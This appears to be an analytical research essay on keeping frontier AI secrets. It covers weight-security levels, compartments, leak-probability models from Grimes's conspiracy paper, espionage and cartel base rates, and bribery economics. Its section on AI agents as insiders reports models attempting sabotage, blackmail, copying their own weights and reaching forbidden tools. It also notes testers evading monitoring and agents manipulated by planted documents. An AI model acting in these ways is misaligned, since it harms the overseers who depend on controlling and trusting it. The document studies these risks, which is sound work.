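The argument is weaker if the leading project is only slightly ahead, because a leak does less damage when competitors are about to discover the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek's models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power. A leak still matters a great deal if the secret is a dangerous ability that the developer has chosen not to release.

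The disk-erasure provision also has a drawback that Yudkowsky says little about. It protects the world from a reckless board by giving a few technical leaders the means to defy the board. Outsiders would have to trust those few people completely.

### What a small core gives up

Yudkowsky's own list also includes a requirement that favours a large organisation. He counts a project's resources as adequate only if it is two years ahead of everyone else, and in 2017 his obvious candidate was DeepMind, because of its "great mass of superior people and unshared tools". He rated a closed group inside a larger, more open organisation below adequate, even though it might seem to offer both secrecy and talent. He wanted an organisation with many very able people who had all passed screening and believed in secrecy, and it is unclear whether enough such people exist.

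He was even more demanding about the few who would lead the technical work. In 2017 he thought that an adequate understanding of alignment essentially had to come from himself or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, though he would not rule out a project led by the researcher Paul Christiano. He explained that people with ordinary caution may be unable to recognise a deeper kind. This plausibly explains why hiring experts is hard, but if he is right, outsiders who have to rely on the project would be trusting two or three people for a quality they could not identify.

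By the time the document came out, its author was less hopeful about his own work. In the comments below it, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed. Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best. Most of those people could work on alignment without seeing a frontier company's secrets, so his proposal is compatible with the case for closure. But it suggests that a small closed team would be a poor place to look for the missing ideas.

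A small core also has fewer people to notice mistakes. Secrecy makes this worse, because reviewers can find a flaw only if they can see the part of the design that contains it. For example, a change in the training data might undermine a safeguard that another team built. If nobody is allowed to see both pieces of work, adding reviewers won't help find the problem.

### Separating use from copying

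Companies can keep a large team but limit what each member is able to do. RAND describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should keep out. The first stops amateurs, and the second stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. Protection against insiders and organised criminals begins at the third. The fourth should withstand most operations by leading intelligence agencies, and the fifth should withstand the few that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level.

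At the second level, the whole relevant development team may still have access to the weights. At the third, RAND calls it critical to reduce the number of authorised people. Companies should also require staff to work with the weights through software that allows experiments but makes illicit copying difficult. Sensitive access should need approval from more than one person, a threshold rule like the one for the panel of checkers.

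This partly settles the experts' dispute about the low tens, because several hundred researchers could use a model while only a few dozen people could obtain its weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so if hardware limits the output of the system that holds them to one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, leaving time for somebody to notice. Some experts found such limits extremely useful, while others found them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

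A limit of this kind does nothing to protect a method that someone can explain over lunch.

### Need-to-know rules and compartments

For methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts and proposed a parallel set of five levels that rely mainly on compartments. Their example is an imaginary Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects a colleague's secret training recipe.

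With no rules, the colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the first level, Dr Chen reads the full recipe on a system that encrypts and logs everything. At the second, she asks her manager, and the other team sends a summary of only what she needs. This depends on managers' judgment, and no technical barrier enforces it. At the third, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software records what passes between compartments. At the fourth, each compartment has separate encryption keys, and each copy is marked so that investigators can trace a leak. At the fifth, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, two people carry the summary between buildings under guard, and nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time.

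Suppose 200 people know a company's methods, and the company divides both the methods and the people into five compartments of 40 people each. One disloyal employee can then give away only about a fifth of the methods, and a rival who wants all of them has to recruit someone in each compartment.

At the strictest level, no employee can follow the whole design. This hinders spies, but it also means nobody inside can vouch for the design. The company could make an exception for a few checkers, but they would then know more than anyone else on the project and would be the obvious people to bribe.

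The higher levels are also unpleasant to work under. The fourth includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of staff's social media posts and a duty to report relationships. The fifth may require people to live on site. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts mostly agreed that such measures are costly but necessary for strong protection, but disagreed about whether the secrets are worth it. A company that adopts them may also lose some of its talented staff.

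### Walls and guards

Some AI companies have begun to restrict access within their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its premises, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

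Such walls mainly protect methods, which an outsider could learn from a screen or an overheard remark. They also reduce the number of employees who learn things by accident. They offer much less protection against someone who is allowed in the room. Prosecutors say one of OpenAI's own engineers was responsible for the recorder in its conference room.

Stricter security requires more security staff, who are insiders too. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by a former employee, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people by early 2024 and was due to double. Some of RAND's experts would have limited access to the weights to about a few dozen people in total. Security staff need not be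 able to copy the weights, but somebody has to administer the accounts and keys, and RAND warns that accounts created for administration or compliance are especially vulnerable to theft.

### How automation changes the count

Until recently, a frontier project needed hundreds of insiders to do the work. Anthropic's figures suggest this is changing. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code that went into its systems in September. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work,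 and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

These numbers weaken the claim that a frontier project must be large because it needs so much talent. They don't show that one engineer can replace 45, since lines of code are a poor measure of useful work and Anthropic still had about 5,000 staff in June. But a project that once needed 200 people with access to its methods might manage with 50, which would appeal equally to people worried about leaks and people planning a plot.

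The need for people who notice errors does not shrink in the same way. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer's colleagues had just enough time to read everything the engineer wrote. If they read no faster now, they can read only about 2% of what the engineer produces now. AI models can read the rest, but a copy of the model that wrote the code may well have the same blind spots.

### AI agents as insiders

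A model that writes the code and runs the experiments needs access to both. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that this makes it an insider. They observe that the two main elements of official American definitions are authorised access and harmful use of that access, whether intentional or not. An AI agent can meet both conditions. In research settings, models have tried to sabotage work, blackmail people, copy their own weights and gain access to tools they were not supposed to use. Yet many rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programs that vet and monitor staff may not cover AI.

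The memo is about government agencies and their contractors, but its reasoning applies at least as well to AI companies, where agents work on the systems that produce their successors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a more mundane example. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase and answers questions from every compartment may reveal material from one compartment to an employee in another, without hostile intent on either side.

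Pistillo and colleagues go too far, however, in calling the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. They concede that bad behaviour in a test designed to provoke it may not occur in ordinary use. A company can also put the same model through the same temptation a thousand times, record everything it does and withdraw its access at once, none of which is possible with an employee. But an outsider may be able to manipulate an agent with a cleverly written document, without bribing anyone.

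Agents are also hard to count. If a thousand copies of a model have access to a secret, it is safer to count every copy, because an attacker might trick any one of them into revealing it. But if the same copies review a design, their approval may be worth little more than one opinion, since a flaw in the shared weights could mislead them all, so it is safer to count them as a single reviewer.

Companies can decide in detail what each agent may access. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked rules for agents' permissions as the third most important priority. The paper discloses that some of its authors have a stake in companies that sell related services, although the wider group produced the ranking. Companies must still trust the people who set the permissions and read the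 monitoring alerts, and METR's testers found ways around the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. An employee who can switch off that monitoring may not need their own access to the weights if an agent with access will copy them.

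## How the risk of a leak grows with the number who know

The risk of a leak depends on how many people know a secret and how likely each of them is to leak it. If 200 people each have the same small chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 200 times as large as for one person. However, each person's chance of leaking is very hard to measure.

The best-known attempt to model this risk is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) by David Robert Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford. Grimes wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. The same mathematics applies to a project's secret, provided that one leak is enough to expose it.

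### The formula

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of giving it away in any one year, on purpose or by accident. One person stays silent for the year with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one leak during the year is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Grimes treats φ as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks arrive at random, as cars do at a traffic light. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance that no leak arrives in t years is then exp(−tφ), so the chance that the secret fails is

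L = 1 − exp(−tφ).

When the risk is small, this is very close to N × p × t, so doubling the number of people, the number of years or the probability per person doubles the risk. A secret that 100 people must keep for ten years is about as likely to leak as one that 1,000 people must keep for one year.

The formula gives implausible results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so even a secret that everyone on Earth knew would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. Results also depend on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counts in weeks and finds that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. The 2016 formula, which counts in years, gives about 160 weeks for the same group. For groups of up to a few thousand, the range that matters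 for an AI company, the choice of unit changes the result by a few percentage points at most.

### Three scandals

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed PRISM, a programme the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to spy on internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors had left African-American men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin was known to cure it. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst revealed that many of the FBI's forensic tests, which had helped to convict innocent people, were worthless.

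Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of having failed was at least 50%. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

| Case | People (N) | Years to exposure (t) | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The PRISM figure means one leak for every 245,000 years of somebody knowing the secret. The FBI figure means one for every 4,000 or so, which is 60 times as many. Over five years, the two values give very different risks for the same group:

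| People who know | Risk at PRISM's p | Risk at the FBI's p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 97% |

The group in the last row is about the size of Anthropic. Anthropic's managers could conclude from the first column that they could tell the whole company everything, or from the second that they should tell almost nobody anything. The formula can't settle which is right, because moving from the first column to the second raises the risk as much as making the group 60 times larger.

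### How large a group can keep a secret

Grimes also calculates the largest group that could keep a secret for a given time: 2,521 people for five years, 1,257 for ten, 628 for twenty and 125 for a century. These limits use the lowest p, from PRISM, and count a secret as safe only while its chance of failure stays below 5%. People sometimes misread them as the point at which secrets collapse.

The limit depends heavily on both the accepted risk of exposure and p. If a plotter would accept a 50% risk instead of 5%, the five-year limit rises from 2,521 people to about 36,000. If the accepted risk stays at 5% but p is the FBI's, the limit falls to 42. A project that could tolerate only a 1% risk over five years, because a leak would be a catastrophe, could tell about 490 people at PRISM's p and 8 at the FBI's.

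At PRISM's p, the paper's best case, a thousand people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure, compared with about three years at the FBI's p. The best case therefore doesn't support the abstract's claim that conspiracies of a thousand or more people "quickly become untenable".

### The correction

The original paper contained an error, though not in the part that matters most here. Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, and he applied the leak rate at the end of the period, when few members were left, to the whole period. His curves for the chance of a leak in these groups therefore rose and then fell. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment under the paper, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that the chance that a secret has leaked by a certain date can never fall as the date gets later.

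Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the leak rate over time:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds).

With this version the curves only ever rise, and the results for groups of constant size don't change.

The corrected formula is the right one for a real project because people who leave still know its secrets, so the number who know keeps growing even if the staff does not. Suppose that 200 people know a company's methods and that 40 of them leave and are replaced each year. By the fifth year 360 people know the methods, and the five years add up to 1,400 person-years in which someone could leak them, instead of 1,000 with no turnover. At the FBI's p, this raises the risk from 21% to 28%. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but considerably more worked on it in total.

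### What three cases can show

Other commenters criticized the estimate of p. Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general figure from three cases when one was more than 50 times the other two. Richard Tol, an economist, thought the observations were too few to support any conclusion and noted that the rest of the mathematics was textbook material. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none, that applying the textbook model to conspiracies was new, and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest estimate.

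Robbins and Tol are right about p. Even if Grimes had known exactly how many people were involved, one exposure date would be weak evidence of the underlying rate, because a well-kept secret can come out early through bad luck. For a single case, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1/27 of Grimes's estimate to about 5 times his estimate.

Bauch's defence of the lowest estimate works for Grimes's purpose but not for a company's. Someone arguing that a faked Moon landing would have come out can safely assume that the conspirators were unusually discreet, because the argument succeeds even then. A company that assumes the same of its own staff is assuming that the risk it needs to estimate is low.

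The estimates are probably also low because Grimes, as he acknowledges, counted far more people than can have known. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, p rises a hundredfold to 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, higher than the FBI figure. The 6,700 in the Tuskegee case are all the present-day officers of the US Public Health Service. In the FBI case, the scandal over hair analysis directly involved 28 examiners, and using 28 instead of 500 gives a p of 0.4% a year.

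The dates are also doubtful. If the FBI's secret began when its laboratory opened in 1932, rather than in 1992 when Whitehurst began to complain, p drops to less than a tenth of Grimes's figure. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the affair became public, so the six years in the table partly measure how long an insider had to complain before anyone listened, rather than how long the insiders kept quiet. The Tuskegee doctors published results in medical journals, but the scandal broke only when newspapers covered the study.

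All three secrets came out, and a sample of exposed secrets can't include those that people kept, so it overstates how likely insiders are to leak. Grimes acknowledges this but expects his inflated head counts, which have the opposite effect, to outweigh it. He may well be right, though nobody can check.

### When people do not leak independently

The model also assumes that each person's decision to leak is independent of anyone else's. In practice, colleagues share managers, pay and grievances. Suppose half of all 1,000-person projects have contented staff with PRISM's p, and half have resentful staff with the FBI's. Over five years, 2% of the contented projects and 66% of the resentful ones leak, or 34% overall. If everyone had the average p, the formula would give 44%.

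Shared causes therefore make the typical project somewhat safer than it would be if people leaked independently, but they also mean that a company can't rely on the average risk. It needs to know whether its own project is at high or low risk, and that can change within weeks after a round of dismissals or a decision that the staff find immoral.

The size of the group may affect p. A founder can choose ten people from old friends but has to hire the next thousand from strangers. A leaker in a small group is also easier to identify, which ought to deter some people. If p rises with N, the risk grows faster than the group does.

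### Known spies among people with clearances

The American government has a much larger sample of people trusted with secrets. PERSEREC, a US defence research centre that studies the reliability of personnel, keeps a database of Americans who have spied against their country. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found 150 of them in public records. The number active peaked at 35 in 1985, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department security clearances. That is about 8 spies for every million people with clearances.

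The number of people who start spying each year is closer to what p measures. In the 1990s it was about two a year. *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an official estimate that 3.2 million people held clearances in 1993. Together these figures give 0.6 new spies per million clearance holders per year, less than a sixth of Grimes's lowest value. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (2017) extended the count to 209 offenders by 2015. Of these, 74 began in the 1980s, or roughly two per million a year.

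At 0.6 per million, a project with 1,000 insiders would have about a 0.3% chance of acquiring a spy in five years. That would be very reassuring, but there are good reasons to think that the true figure for an AI company is much higher:

- The database covers only publicly known cases. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that nobody can say how many spies remain classified or undiscovered.
- Most people with clearances know little that a foreign government would pay for. FAS notes that the official count includes everyone judged eligible, whether or not they ever saw anything secret.
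- Spying for a foreign state is only one kind of leak. Herbig's study includes some people who gave secrets to the press or the public, such as Snowden, but few cases of carelessness ever lead to a prosecution.

Some of the errors make the rate too high. A quarter of the spies in the 2002 study had no clearance when they began, so they don't belong in a rate for cleared people. Another quarter were caught before they could hand anything over, and a project might count those cases as successes. But someone who knows a secret that a great power badly wants is a much greater risk than an ordinary clearance holder, and neither correction comes close to offsetting that difference.

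### The bomb and the codebreakers

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, had four known wartime spies. Historians had long known of Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, report that historians confirmed the fourth, Oscar Seborer, in September 2019. If about 4,000 people worked at the laboratory for two and a half years, the rate was four spies in 10,000 person-years, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per person-year, more than 600 times the rate for cleared Americans in the 1990s.

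The Soviet Union wanted the bomb badly and had sympathisers to recruit from. Herbig and Wiskoff note that decoded Soviet wartime cables contain code names for some 350 cooperating Americans across government and industry. But recruitment was harder than that total suggests. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet intelligence started with a list of American scientists to approach and never successfully contacted any of them. For a couple of years its main source on the Manhattan Project was in Britain, with which the Americans were sharing information. A company's N likewise includes the staff of its partners and cloud providers.

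Security officers on the project listened to telephone calls and read the mail. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that they caught no spy at Los Alamos and that the leaks stayed unknown for about the first five years of the atomic age. An estimate of p based on the cases detected by 1946 would have been zero. The fourth spy came to light more than seventy years after the war, so the present count may still be too low.

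OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, concludes that the Manhattan Project succeeded in hiding its work on the atomic bomb from Germany and Japan but was less successful with the Soviet Union.

People who believe that large groups can keep secrets usually point to Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War. Around 10,000 people worked there at its peak, and the public learned little about it until the 1970s. For 10,000 people keeping a secret for 30 years, Grimes's formula gives a 70% chance of exposure with the PRISM estimate of p and near certainty with the FBI estimate. The lack of a public leak over those 300,000 person-years suggests that p at Bletchley Park was below about 1 × 10⁻⁵.

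The silence of Bletchley Park's staff is impressive, but most of them saw only a small part of the work, so far fewer than 10,000 people could have told the whole story. And John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the war. As with the atomic bomb, the secret was kept from the public but not from a determined foreign intelligence service, the sort of adversary an AI company has most reason to fear.

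### Price-fixing cartels

Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are a good test of whether small groups are better at keeping secrets. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. They had 7.4 member firms on average, and the largest had 35.

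In theory, a cartel with more members should break up sooner. As members join, each firm's share of the profits shrinks, while the gain from secretly undercutting the others stays about the same and cheating becomes harder to spot. Levenstein and Suslow tested whether cartels above some critical size behaved differently and found no significant effect. Many of the large cartels had trade associations helping to run them, and cartels with such help were less likely to collapse from within, so good organisation may have made up for the disadvantage of size. But the sample leaves out every cartel that the authorities never caught, and probably many that fell apart within months, so it can't show how size affects cartels in general.

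The study shows that a secret can be short-lived even when few people know it. If four people at each firm knew, the average cartel had about 30 insiders. A median life of seven years would then imply that each insider had about a 0.35% chance per year of ending the cartel, about 14 times the FBI figure. This overestimates the risk of leaks, because cartels also collapse when members cheat on prices or new competitors appear, and the authorities broke up many of them.

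Amnesty shows more clearly how much p can change. In 1993, the US Department of Justice began to guarantee that the first cartel member to come forward would escape prosecution. Applications for amnesty then rose from about one a year to about two a month, according to an American official cited by Levenstein and Suslow. The firms had much the same secrets as before, but the reward for giving them up first had grown.

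### Which rate fits an AI company

| Evidence | Rough rate per person per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared Americans, 1990s | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Known spies, in the year they began |
| PRISM and Tuskegee | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Public exposure, with N too large |
| Bletchley Park | Below 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Public exposure only |
| FBI forensics | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Public exposure |
| Los Alamos | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Known spies |
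| Cartels | 3 × 10⁻³ | Any cause of collapse |

The highest rate is several thousand times the lowest, partly because the rates measure different things. Los Alamos looks like the best guide for secrets that a rich and patient adversary wants. If 200 people know a company's key methods and p is 4 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of a leak within five years is about one in three. This rough estimate rests on one laboratory. The Soviet Union's appeal to idealists in the 1940s has no exact equivalent today, but engineers at AI companies change employers freely, which nobody at Los Alamos could do in wartime.

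Some people in the field expect leaks to be more likely. In its published internal policy for keeping dangerous research secret, the AI company Conjecture argues that "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74% chance that all of them do. At 95% each, the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture offers these figures as illustrations, not measurements. But its most optimistic case, a 1% chance that a given person ever leaks, is about eight times what the FBI's p implies over five years. The policy is mainly about accidental leaks, which are probably far more common than betrayal.

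### Secrets of different kinds

A single value of p for a whole company is also misleading because its secrets differ. According to Conjecture's policy, a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years, and one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred. The formula already accounts for time, so at the FBI's p, 500 people keeping a method secret for one year, until competitors discover it, run an 11% risk of a leak, while 50 people guarding weights for five years run a 6% risk.

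The number of secrets matters because people forget what they are allowed to say. Conjecture applies secrecy to whole projects instead of individual ideas so that staff have fewer rules to remember, and accepts that this will keep more information secret than necessary. But anyone who needs one idea from a project may then have to join the list of people who know all of it.

Methods also leak more easily than weights. Under Conjecture's policy, even a hint that the company is interested in a known technique is a leak, because it could draw attention to the technique. An engineer may drop such a hint without noticing, but nobody copies a model's weights by accident, so for most insiders p should be much lower for weights than for methods.

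Grimes's model treats any leak as a complete loss of secrecy, which is more realistic for weights than for methods. A rival who learns one trick out of twenty has gained something but cannot yet build the same system. For methods, it is more useful to estimate how much is likely to leak than whether anything will.

### What compartments do to the odds

Dividing a project into compartments has little effect on the chance of a leak, but it greatly reduces how much leaks. In the earlier example, a company split its methods, and the 200 people who knew them, into five equal compartments. At the FBI's p, the chance that at least one of the 200 leaks within five years is 21%, which without compartments is also the chance of losing all the methods.

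With compartments, the chance that somebody leaks is still 21%, but the chance of a leak from any one compartment is only 4.8%, so the company should expect to lose about 5% of its methods instead of 21%. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all five compartments leak is about one in four million.

Few companies could get the risk of a total loss close to one in four million, because somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. Suppose that five more people, perhaps senior researchers and outside checkers, can see all five compartments. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 0.6%, about 25,000 times the chance of losing everything through separate leaks. These five people therefore account for almost all the risk of a total loss. A determined rival would also recruit in one compartment after another, so the separate leaks would not be independent.

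Compartments can protect an inside plot in the same way, by keeping most of the staff ignorant of it. Grimes answers this objection for medical conspiracies in his 2021 paper by pointing out that scientists outside the plot would test the results and find the fraud. That is a fair answer for published science, but it is much weaker for an AI company because outsiders can't examine its unpublished models.

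### Who should confide in whom

The economics paper *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) studies how a secretive organisation should share information among its members. It considers criminals who cooperate better if they know incriminating things about each other, since each can then punish the others for cheating. But when the police catch one member, they also catch everyone whose secrets that member holds. The paper suggests that similar reasoning applies to lawful firms whose rivals try to hire away well-informed staff.

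Their simplest example has four members, A, B, C and D. The organisation gains 1 from better cooperation for each member who reveals their secret to at least one other person, and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police have a 1/4 chance of catching A directly and the same chance of catching B.

If A confides in B, the extra danger is that the police catch B but would have missed A. The expected cost is

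2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8,

which is less than the gain of 1, so A should confide in B, and B in A by the same reasoning. If the loss from each capture were 6 instead of 2, the cost would be 9/8, and it would be better for them to tell each other nothing.

C and D each have a chance β, at least 1/4, of being caught directly. If C confides in D, the expected loss rises by 2β(1 − β). A and B already hold each other's secrets, so catching either exposes both, which happens with probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. If C confides in one of them instead, the expected loss rises by 2 × 7/16 × (1 − β).

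The better choice depends on whether β is above or below 7/16. At β = 0.3, confiding in D costs 0.42 and confiding in A or B costs 0.61, so the organisation should consist of two separate pairs. At β = 0.6, confiding in D costs 0.48 and confiding in A or B costs 0.35, so both C and D should confide in A or B, who become a hub that holds everyone's secrets. In the full model, too, pairs tend to be best when all members face similar risks, and a hub tends to be best when a few are much safer than the rest. In some conditions, it is best for nobody to share anything.

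Under Conjecture's policy, each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and staff on one project are not supposed to know what other secret projects exist. But one coordinator has access to everything, so that somebody can settle disputes and see what the whole company is doing. The policy names three successors to the coordinator, in order. On Baccara and Bar-Isaac's reasoning, giving one person access to everything is sensible only if that person is considerably less likely to leak than the others.

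That condition is harder to meet in an AI company than in the simple example, where a person's chance of being caught does not depend on what they know. A rival chooses its targets, and the person who knows everything is the most valuable target. In another version of the model, the police find people through their criminal activity, so the best hub may be someone who attracts no attention because they take no part in the day-to-day work. An AI company could imitate this by hiding the identities of the people who see the whole design. But if those people are checkers, outsiders would have to rely on assurances from people whose names they did not know.

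## What makes an insider take a bribe or defect

A single leak rate p leaves out the decisions behind it. People compare what they would gain with what they might lose, as cartel members did once prosecutors offered amnesty. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) laid the basis for the usual economic model of such decisions. The paper is about police officers and other enforcers, but its reasoning applies to anyone in a position of trust.

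### The price of one person

With a penalty and a moral cost included, the model predicts that an insider accepts a bribe b if

b > q(R + S) + m.

Here q is the chance of getting caught, R is the future income the insider would then lose, and S is the penalty, with prison time converted into money. The moral cost m is the smallest payment the insider would accept if there were no danger.

In *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides, the economist Ben Olken uses a version in which an insider who gets caught also loses the bribe. That divides the right-hand side by 1 − q, which makes little difference when detection is unlikely.

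An illustration needs a salary. Anthropic recently advertised a job investigating threats to the company at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, according to The American Prospect. Suppose an employee at the top of that range could earn only $80,000 after a scandal. Over ten years the loss is $1.5 million, which is R. Let S be $1 million and m $300,000. An unpaid volunteer has the same S and m, but no salary to lose, so R is zero. All of these numbers are invented except the advertised salary. The smallest bribe that would work is then:

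| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $800,000 | $350,000 |
| Volunteer | $500,000 | $320,000 |

A good salary deters bribery only if the insider thinks the bribe might be noticed. If the insider expects a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the salary adds $300,000 to the price. At one in fifty, it adds only $30,000, and nearly all the protection comes from m.

There is some evidence that monitoring and higher pay reduce corruption. In 1996, the city of Buenos Aires began monitoring what hospital purchasing officers paid for basic supplies. Olken's slides show that prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, then partly recovered as the monitoring slackened. Better-paid officers got no lower prices than others while monitoring was strict, presumably because everyone was careful, but they got noticeably lower prices once it slackened. In experiments where exam candidates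 offered bribes to graders, graders on higher wages were less likely to accept, both in a laboratory and in a developing country. *On the economic incentives for taking bribes* also finds that public officials took more bribes when their pay was low relative to the private sector, and fewer when conviction was likely or punishment severe.

Raising q is harder than it looks. In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, some villages were told that government auditors would certainly inspect their new road, while the rest faced the usual 4% chance. About 19% of spending still went missing in the villages that expected an audit, compared with about 28% in the others. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly bad paperwork, which doesn't prove theft. Officials in those villages also gave more of the work to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine.

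The problem is worse for someone who checks an AI design. Honest reviewers miss a large share of flaws, so a checker who was bribed to ignore a flaw looks the same as one who missed it. Unless investigators find the payment itself, q is tiny, and the project is relying on the checker's conscience whatever salary it pays. A salary does more to deter someone from copying a model's weights, because copying leaves traces that a company can look for.

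### Bonds, and what colleagues do

Becker and Stigler proposed making enforcers buy their jobs. Someone who has paid a large sum up front, and earns it back over the years through a generous wage, has a lot to lose. Shares that an employee receives over several years have a similar effect if the employee forfeits the rest for misconduct.

A volunteer could post a bond too, but in the example, at q = 0.2, the bond would have to be $1.5 million to make the volunteer as expensive to bribe as the employee. That would exclude nearly everyone except the rich. Olken also points out that large entry fees tempt the employer to dismiss people without cause and keep the money. This would be especially dangerous with checkers, because a project that could confiscate their bonds could threaten anyone inclined to report a flaw.

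In theory, a large enough penalty can replace monitoring. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* calls this the "burn them in oil" solution and notes that it arises naturally in some economic models. But a real company can't impose unlimited penalties, and people who are sure that nobody is looking won't think much about the penalty.

The chance of getting caught also depends on colleagues. In another of Olken's models, the chance is 1 − c, where c is the share of colleagues who are themselves corrupt. Ignoring S and m, an insider who would lose the bribe if caught then accepts if

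R < b × c / (1 − c).

With R at $1.5 million, an offer of $4.5 million is tempting only once more than a quarter of the group is corrupt. A briber would first have to win over 26 people by some other means in a group of 100, but only three in a group of eight. Once the corrupt share passes a quarter, the rest have a reason to follow, so corruption can persist after its original cause has gone. In the same model, a short crackdown can have a lasting effect if it pushes the share back below that threshold. Real colleagues don't report each other as mechanically as the model assumes, but it is still a reason to worry about very small teams in which everyone covers for everyone else.

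### Would volunteers be harder to corrupt?

R is actually above zero for some volunteers. A well-known professor who took a bribe to approve a dangerous AI could lose a career worth as much as the employee's. A student who listens to recordings anonymously, like one of the hundred volunteers in the 2013 proposal, has very little reputation at stake. Whether volunteers resist bribes therefore depends on who they are and whether the public knows their names.

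All else being equal, volunteers also have to be more principled than employees to be as expensive to bribe. At q = 0.2, the volunteer in the example would need a moral cost of $600,000, twice the employee's. People who give up their evenings to make AI safe may well be that principled. Paying those who aren't is the obvious remedy, but it might weaken the conviction that made them volunteer.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this sort of effect in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They sent Israeli school pupils door to door to collect for charity. Pupils promised 1% of what they raised collected about a third less than unpaid pupils, and those promised 10% still collected slightly less than the unpaid pupils. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby.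 About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when offered annual compensation.

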